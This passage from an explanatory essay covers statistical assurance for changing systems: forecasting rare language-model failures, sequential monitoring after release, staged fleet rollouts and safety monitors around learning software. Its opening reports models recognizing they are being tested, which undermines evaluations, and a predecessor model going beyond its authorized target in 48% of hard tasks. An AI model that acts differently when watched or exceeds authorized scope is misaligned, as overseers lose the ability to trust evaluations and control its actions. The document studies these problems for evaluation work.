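With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3% if the model recognizes none of them as tests, 0.41% if it recognizes 26%, and 3% if it recognizes 90%. If it recognizes all of them, the tests give no bound. Moderate recognition raises the bound only slightly, but testers need an upper limit on a, the share of tests the model recognizes, and counting the model's remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit.

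OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, would go beyond its authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also found low rates of misbehavior in its own tests of Astra. But according to the news site Transformer, Apollo said that because the model recognized tests more often, these rates did not provide "substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

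Six days after release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, to add a similar warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Tasks from real work should be harder to recognize as tests, so this result may be more informative than the 0%, but it shows only an improvement, not a low failure rate.

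### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Failures can first appear after release even if a model does not recognize tests and its use does not change, because developers may test it on a thousand queries and then let it answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from the small test.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Testers who record one answer per query learn only whether that answer was a failure. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows a particular unwanted behavior. They can do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful text. Two queries that both produced safe answers might have elicitation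 probabilities of one in a million and one in a thousand.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in queries. The researchers fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

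For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in 10,000 among 100 queries and one in 1,000 among 1,000 queries. The line then gives the last two rows of this table.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 |

If the testers had recorded only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. Using the rule of three, they would then have put the average failure rate below 0.3%, which is consistent with zero to 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The forecast is that at least one of those 100,000 queries will probably be quite risky.

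Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This accuracy is useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety limit, since the true value behind a forecast of 2% could be 0.2% or 20%.

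The method assumes that the queries the model receives in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest that developers collect test queries from earlier use or a small trial release. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new applications for it.

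As with a new kind of driving, a small change in the mix of queries can make the forecast useless. If one query in 10,000 is now of a new kind that causes a failure half the time, 100,000 queries will include about ten of them and lead to about five failures. A test of 1,000 queries from the new mix would have a 90% chance of including none of the new kind, and a test run before the change could not have included any. Vaid's accepted cheats are an example, since a forecast based only on lone agents would have no data on them.

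Repeated sampling does not solve the problem of test recognition either. If a model recognizes a query as a test, it may do so every time, and then every sample will make the query look safer than it is.

The forecast also requires testers to choose the behavior in advance, because they cannot measure the probability of a failure they have not defined. With a frozen hide-and-seek agent, they could have estimated the chance of surfing in each arena and looked for the arenas where it was highest, but only if they had first realized that a seeker could ride a box.

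## Whether monitoring after release can replace a demonstration

Testers cannot forecast a failure they have not thought to define, but they may recognize it when it happens. Some researchers therefore propose monitoring a system continuously after release instead of relying on one demonstration beforehand. Monitoring does not require the system to stay the same, since its purpose is to detect harmful changes. The drawback is that its evidence comes from failures that have already happened in real use.

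### Checking the data at any time

An ordinary statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the analyst looks at the data once, after an amount of use chosen in advance. An analyst who repeats the test every day risks a false alarm each time, and will almost certainly get one eventually.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test for machine-learning models that avoids this problem. Engineers first run the model on examples with known answers and calculate an upper bound on its normal error rate. Once the model is in use, they keep recalculating a lower bound on its average error rate since release. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance set in advance. For example, if the normal rate is at most 4% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, they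 raise the alarm once they are confident that the average rate in use is above 9%. The lower bound is set low enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if conditions drift in unknown ways.

The tolerance separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, then gave it batches of 50 images that were clean, blurred, overlaid with a zigzag or moved in a random direction. They repeated each test 50 times, looking for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error rate that much, although they look the least damaged to people.

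Being able to check results at any time makes a test less sensitive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulated school trial in which an ordinary test planned for 200 pupils per group would detect a real effect 52% of the time. At 200 pupils per group, tests that allowed continuous checking had detected it only 17% to 21% of the time, though they reached 89% to 95% with 1,000 pupils per group.

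Monitoring also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce this burden in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* by using a second model to supply most of the answers and a few true answers to correct its bias. In one experiment, they monitored a question-answering language model and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

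Both methods average all errors since monitoring began, so good early performance can hide a later decline. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of its first 1,000 tasks and 30% of the tasks after that, and the limit is 15%. The average doesn't reach the limit until about 333 tasks after the change, and concluding with confidence that it has exceeded the limit takes still more data. Other methods test the current error rate instead. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method.

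*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* applies monitoring to models that keep adapting after release, to decide when to take them offline. Its method does not need the correct answers for inputs the model receives in use, but it depends on assumptions about the model's errors that are hard to check. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on gradually worsening images, it raised no alarm. Their own monitor raised one about 160 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

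### How long detection takes

A monitor for road deaths can compare two explanations of the same record. Let λ₀ be the normal death rate and λ₁ the higher rate that the monitor should detect. After n miles and k deaths, the higher rate explains the record better than the normal one by a factor of

L = (λ₁/λ₀)^k × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)n).

Suppose λ₀ is 1 death per 100 million miles and λ₁ is 2. Every death then doubles L, and every 100 million miles driven divides it by about 2.7. The analyst raises an alarm when L reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

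This limits false alarms because, if the death rate is still normal, L behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1. A gambler who plans to stop at 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, because a higher chance would push the expected amount of money above 1. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the general rule, called Ville's inequality, which holds however often the analyst checks.

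If the death rate has risen to λ₁, the logarithm of L grows on average by

I = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

per mile. This is the information gained per mile. The alarm comes when the logarithm reaches ln(1/α), so the expected delay is approximately

N = ln(1/α) / I.

If the death rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100 million miles, I is 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386 per 100 million miles. Since ln(20) is 2.996, the delay is (2.996/0.386) × 100 million, or about 776 million miles. By then the fleet would have had 15 or 16 deaths, about eight more than at the normal rate.

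The table applies the formula to other changes, for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The hard-braking rate is an invented example.

| Change | Miles before the alarm | Failures by then | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths rise from 1 to 2 per 100 million miles | 776 million | 15 or 16 | 3.7 years |
| Deaths rise from 1 to 10 per 100 million miles | 21 million | about 2 | 5 weeks |
| Injury crashes rise from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles | 11.6 million | 15 or 16 | 3 weeks |
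| Hard braking rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000 miles | 78,000 | 15 or 16 | 3 hours |

Detecting a doubling of the failure rate always takes about 15 or 16 failures, so the delay depends on how quickly they occur. Monitoring can therefore serve much of the purpose of a demonstration when failures are frequent and mild, because a company can find and correct the change before it does much harm. Larger increases are easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay in detecting a rise in a machine-learning model's errors is shorter when the rise is larger.

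The estimate of 776 million miles is optimistic, partly because it assumes that monitoring begins at the moment of the change. L tends to fall during normal driving, so a monitor that had already run for 271 million normal miles would need roughly 215 million miles more than the estimate to detect the doubling. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of them crosses the threshold. But this weakens the limit on false alarms. Weekly tests with a threshold of 20 guarantee only that the first false alarm will take at least 20 weeks on average. Guaranteeing an average of at least 20 years would require a threshold of about 1,040, and detecting the doubling would then take 1.8 billion miles and 36 deaths. The guarantee is cautious, so a lower threshold might be enough in practice.

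A company that resumes monitoring after a false alarm also has to limit how often further false alarms occur. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) treats this limit as a separate requirement, a cap on the expected number of false alarms per unit of time.

The calculation also requires a known normal rate, but Waymo has driven too few miles to know its own death rate precisely. It could instead use human drivers' death rate as a fixed limit. Suppose Waymo's death rate then rose fivefold, from 0.2 to 1 per 100 million miles. The new rate would still be below the human rate of about 1.1, so the monitor would not be expected to raise an alarm.

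If the company updates its software every four weeks, the fleet drives only 16 million miles on each release. Over that distance, L could reach 20 only after five deaths, and even if a release doubled the death rate, the chance of that many would be about 1 in 47,000. If an update made deaths ten times as frequent, a test designed for that increase would still have only a 48% chance of raising an alarm before the next release. The analyst could continue one test across several releases, but this would help only if the fault remained in all of them.

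For some systems, even one failure is too many. A monitor on an aircraft's flight controls might sound an alarm after the first crash, which could ground other aircraft but would not help the passengers on that flight. Copies of the same software can also fail together before anyone can respond, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day.

### Failures that reach the record late or never

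Analysts can respond only to failures they know about. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in a public database of AI incidents. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover about 97 million miles in that time. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days, in which the same fleet would cover about 6 million miles.

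California also collects miles driven, which an analyst needs to tell whether an increase in crashes comes from a rising failure rate or a growing fleet. In the state's data, the number of collisions stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS points out.

If people record only half of all failures, detection takes twice as many miles. The problem is worse if the recorded share changes along with the system. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate but halves the share of failures that people record. The recorded rate stays the same, so no amount of monitoring will reveal the change. This could happen if a software assistant moved from tasks its users understand to tasks they cannot check.

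### Letting exposure grow in stages

Companies can limit the harm from an undetected fault by starting with a small fleet and expanding it only as it builds a record of safe operation. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how quickly a fleet can expand. They start from an assessor's confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, such as a serious crash. After a period without mishaps, they calculate a confidence horizon, which is how much further the system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit.

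For example, suppose an assessor is 92% confident that there is no such fault and accepts a 5% risk of a mishap. The confidence horizon is then five times as long as the past operation. In the worst case, a faulty system would have had about a 69% chance of operating that long without a mishap, so the good record reduces the chance that the system is faulty only from 8% to 5.7%. A faulty system would have an 84% chance of a mishap over the confidence horizon, so the overall risk is 84% of 5.7%, or 4.8%.

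A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. It then takes 2.45 (√6) times as long to reach six times as much operation, so one safe year supports another 1.45 years instead of five. The table gives the horizon after one year without a mishap, at 95% confidence.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Fleet of constant size | Fleet growing at a constant rate |
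|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

Most of the confidence in a vehicle's long-term safety has to exist before it starts driving. Bishop and colleagues consider complete freedom from faults plausible for simple safety systems on vehicles in mines and factories, but not for the driving software of cars on public roads. For such cars, their method covers only a short early period, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have a serious crash. A single mishap also reduces the calculated confidence to zero, since it proves that a fault exists.

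The same approach could apply to software updates. Suppose a new release begins on 1% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, and the assessor is again 92% confident in it. After 40,000 miles without a mishap in the first week, the release may drive 200,000 in the second and 1.2 million in the third, before the whole fleet receives it in the fourth. If the release had a fault that caused a death every million miles, the first three stages would have a 76% chance of exposing it. If the fault instead doubled a normal death rate of 1 per 100 million miles, the release would have a 97% chance of passing all three.

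Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, so their formula strictly requires the system to return to the first stage after every update. They would still count earlier operation if the company could convincingly demonstrate that the update did not reduce safety.

A partial reset might be reasonable between these extremes. In the seasonal example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, about eight winter scenarios counted as one summer scenario. If the same ratio applied to an update, 1.6 million safe miles with the old release would count as 200,000 miles with the new one, and the new release could start on a quarter of the fleet. But the ratio comes from one example in which the software did not change, and nobody has shown that it would keep the risk within the agreed limit after an update.

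Philip Koopman objects to the whole approach in his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, arguing that expanding a deployment because it has had no mishaps so far exposes other road users to undue risk. He thinks phased updates have the same problem, and would base each expansion on the complete safety argument instead. Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) acknowledges that some of the uncertainty that ought to be resolved before large-scale use can be resolved only through large-scale use. It recommends combining testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and a strong safety culture. Staging limits the number of people exposed to a very bad release, but nearly all the assurance against modest increases in rare failures has to come from this other evidence.

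### Near misses and other early signals

Near misses are much more common than deaths, so a monitor can detect a change in them much sooner. Before anyone was hurt, Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault by investigating a rise in violations. Bishop and colleagues note that the main difficulty with such signals is establishing how they relate to accidents.

Suppose a fleet brakes hard 10,000 times for every death it causes. If an update makes every kind of dangerous situation twice as common, hard braking and deaths will both double, and the monitor will detect the change within hours. But if the update makes the cars overlook some pedestrians, the cars will not brake for those pedestrians. Hard braking could fall by 10% while deaths doubled, leaving only 4,500 hard-braking events per death. Analysts would have to count deaths to find out that the ratio had changed, which they had hoped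 to avoid by monitoring hard braking. A rise in near misses such as hard braking is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a stable or falling number is weak evidence that a changed system is still safe.

Engineers can also measure how well a safeguard is working. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft that uses machine learning to steer itself on the ground. A safeguard must disengage the machine-learning system if the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. If operators later allow a larger deviation, the paper recommends that they keep counting failures by the original, stricter definition. They can then see a rising risk before any harm occurs, which counting by the new definition would hide.

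### Fixed limits around a changing system

Engineers can also limit how much the system changes. An assistant that learns from every task could save its new notes and tools for a monthly release instead of using them immediately. Its behavior would then stay fixed long enough for an ordinary reliability test. However, the assistant might repeat a known mistake for up to a month.

A restricted operating domain reduces the number of situations that testers have to cover. A boundary on a map stays in place when engineers retrain the driving software, although the traffic inside it can still change.

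Another option is to put a fixed safeguard around software that keeps learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes a shield, a separate component that interferes only when the learning system is about to violate a written safety rule. Like the program that rejects unbalanced accounting entries, a shield can keep working whatever the system learns, but only against the dangers its rule describes.

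Many safeguards catch only a share of dangerous situations, and that share can fall as the main system learns. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a conventional program used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios with the same braking program. The table compares two versions in heavy vehicle traffic.

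| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometer without the braking program | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the program prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometer with the program | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Without the braking program, the fifth version of the network had 26% fewer crashes, but the complete car crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the program could prevent, and the program could prevent fewer of those that remained. An engineer who assumed the program was still as effective as before would have underestimated the complete car's average crash rate across all traffic conditions by 39%.

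Terrosi and colleagues caution that their car was very immature, crashing every kilometer or two without the braking program, so the experiment does not show how common this problem is in real vehicles. They also turned the program on only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could not cause a crash by braking unnecessarily, as a real program could.

A safeguard's effectiveness is harder to measure on the road than in a simulation. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, including how other drivers would have reacted.

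Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the driving network and its safeguard together after every change to the network. A simple speed limiter would need less retesting because it can enforce the same maximum speed whatever the network has learned.
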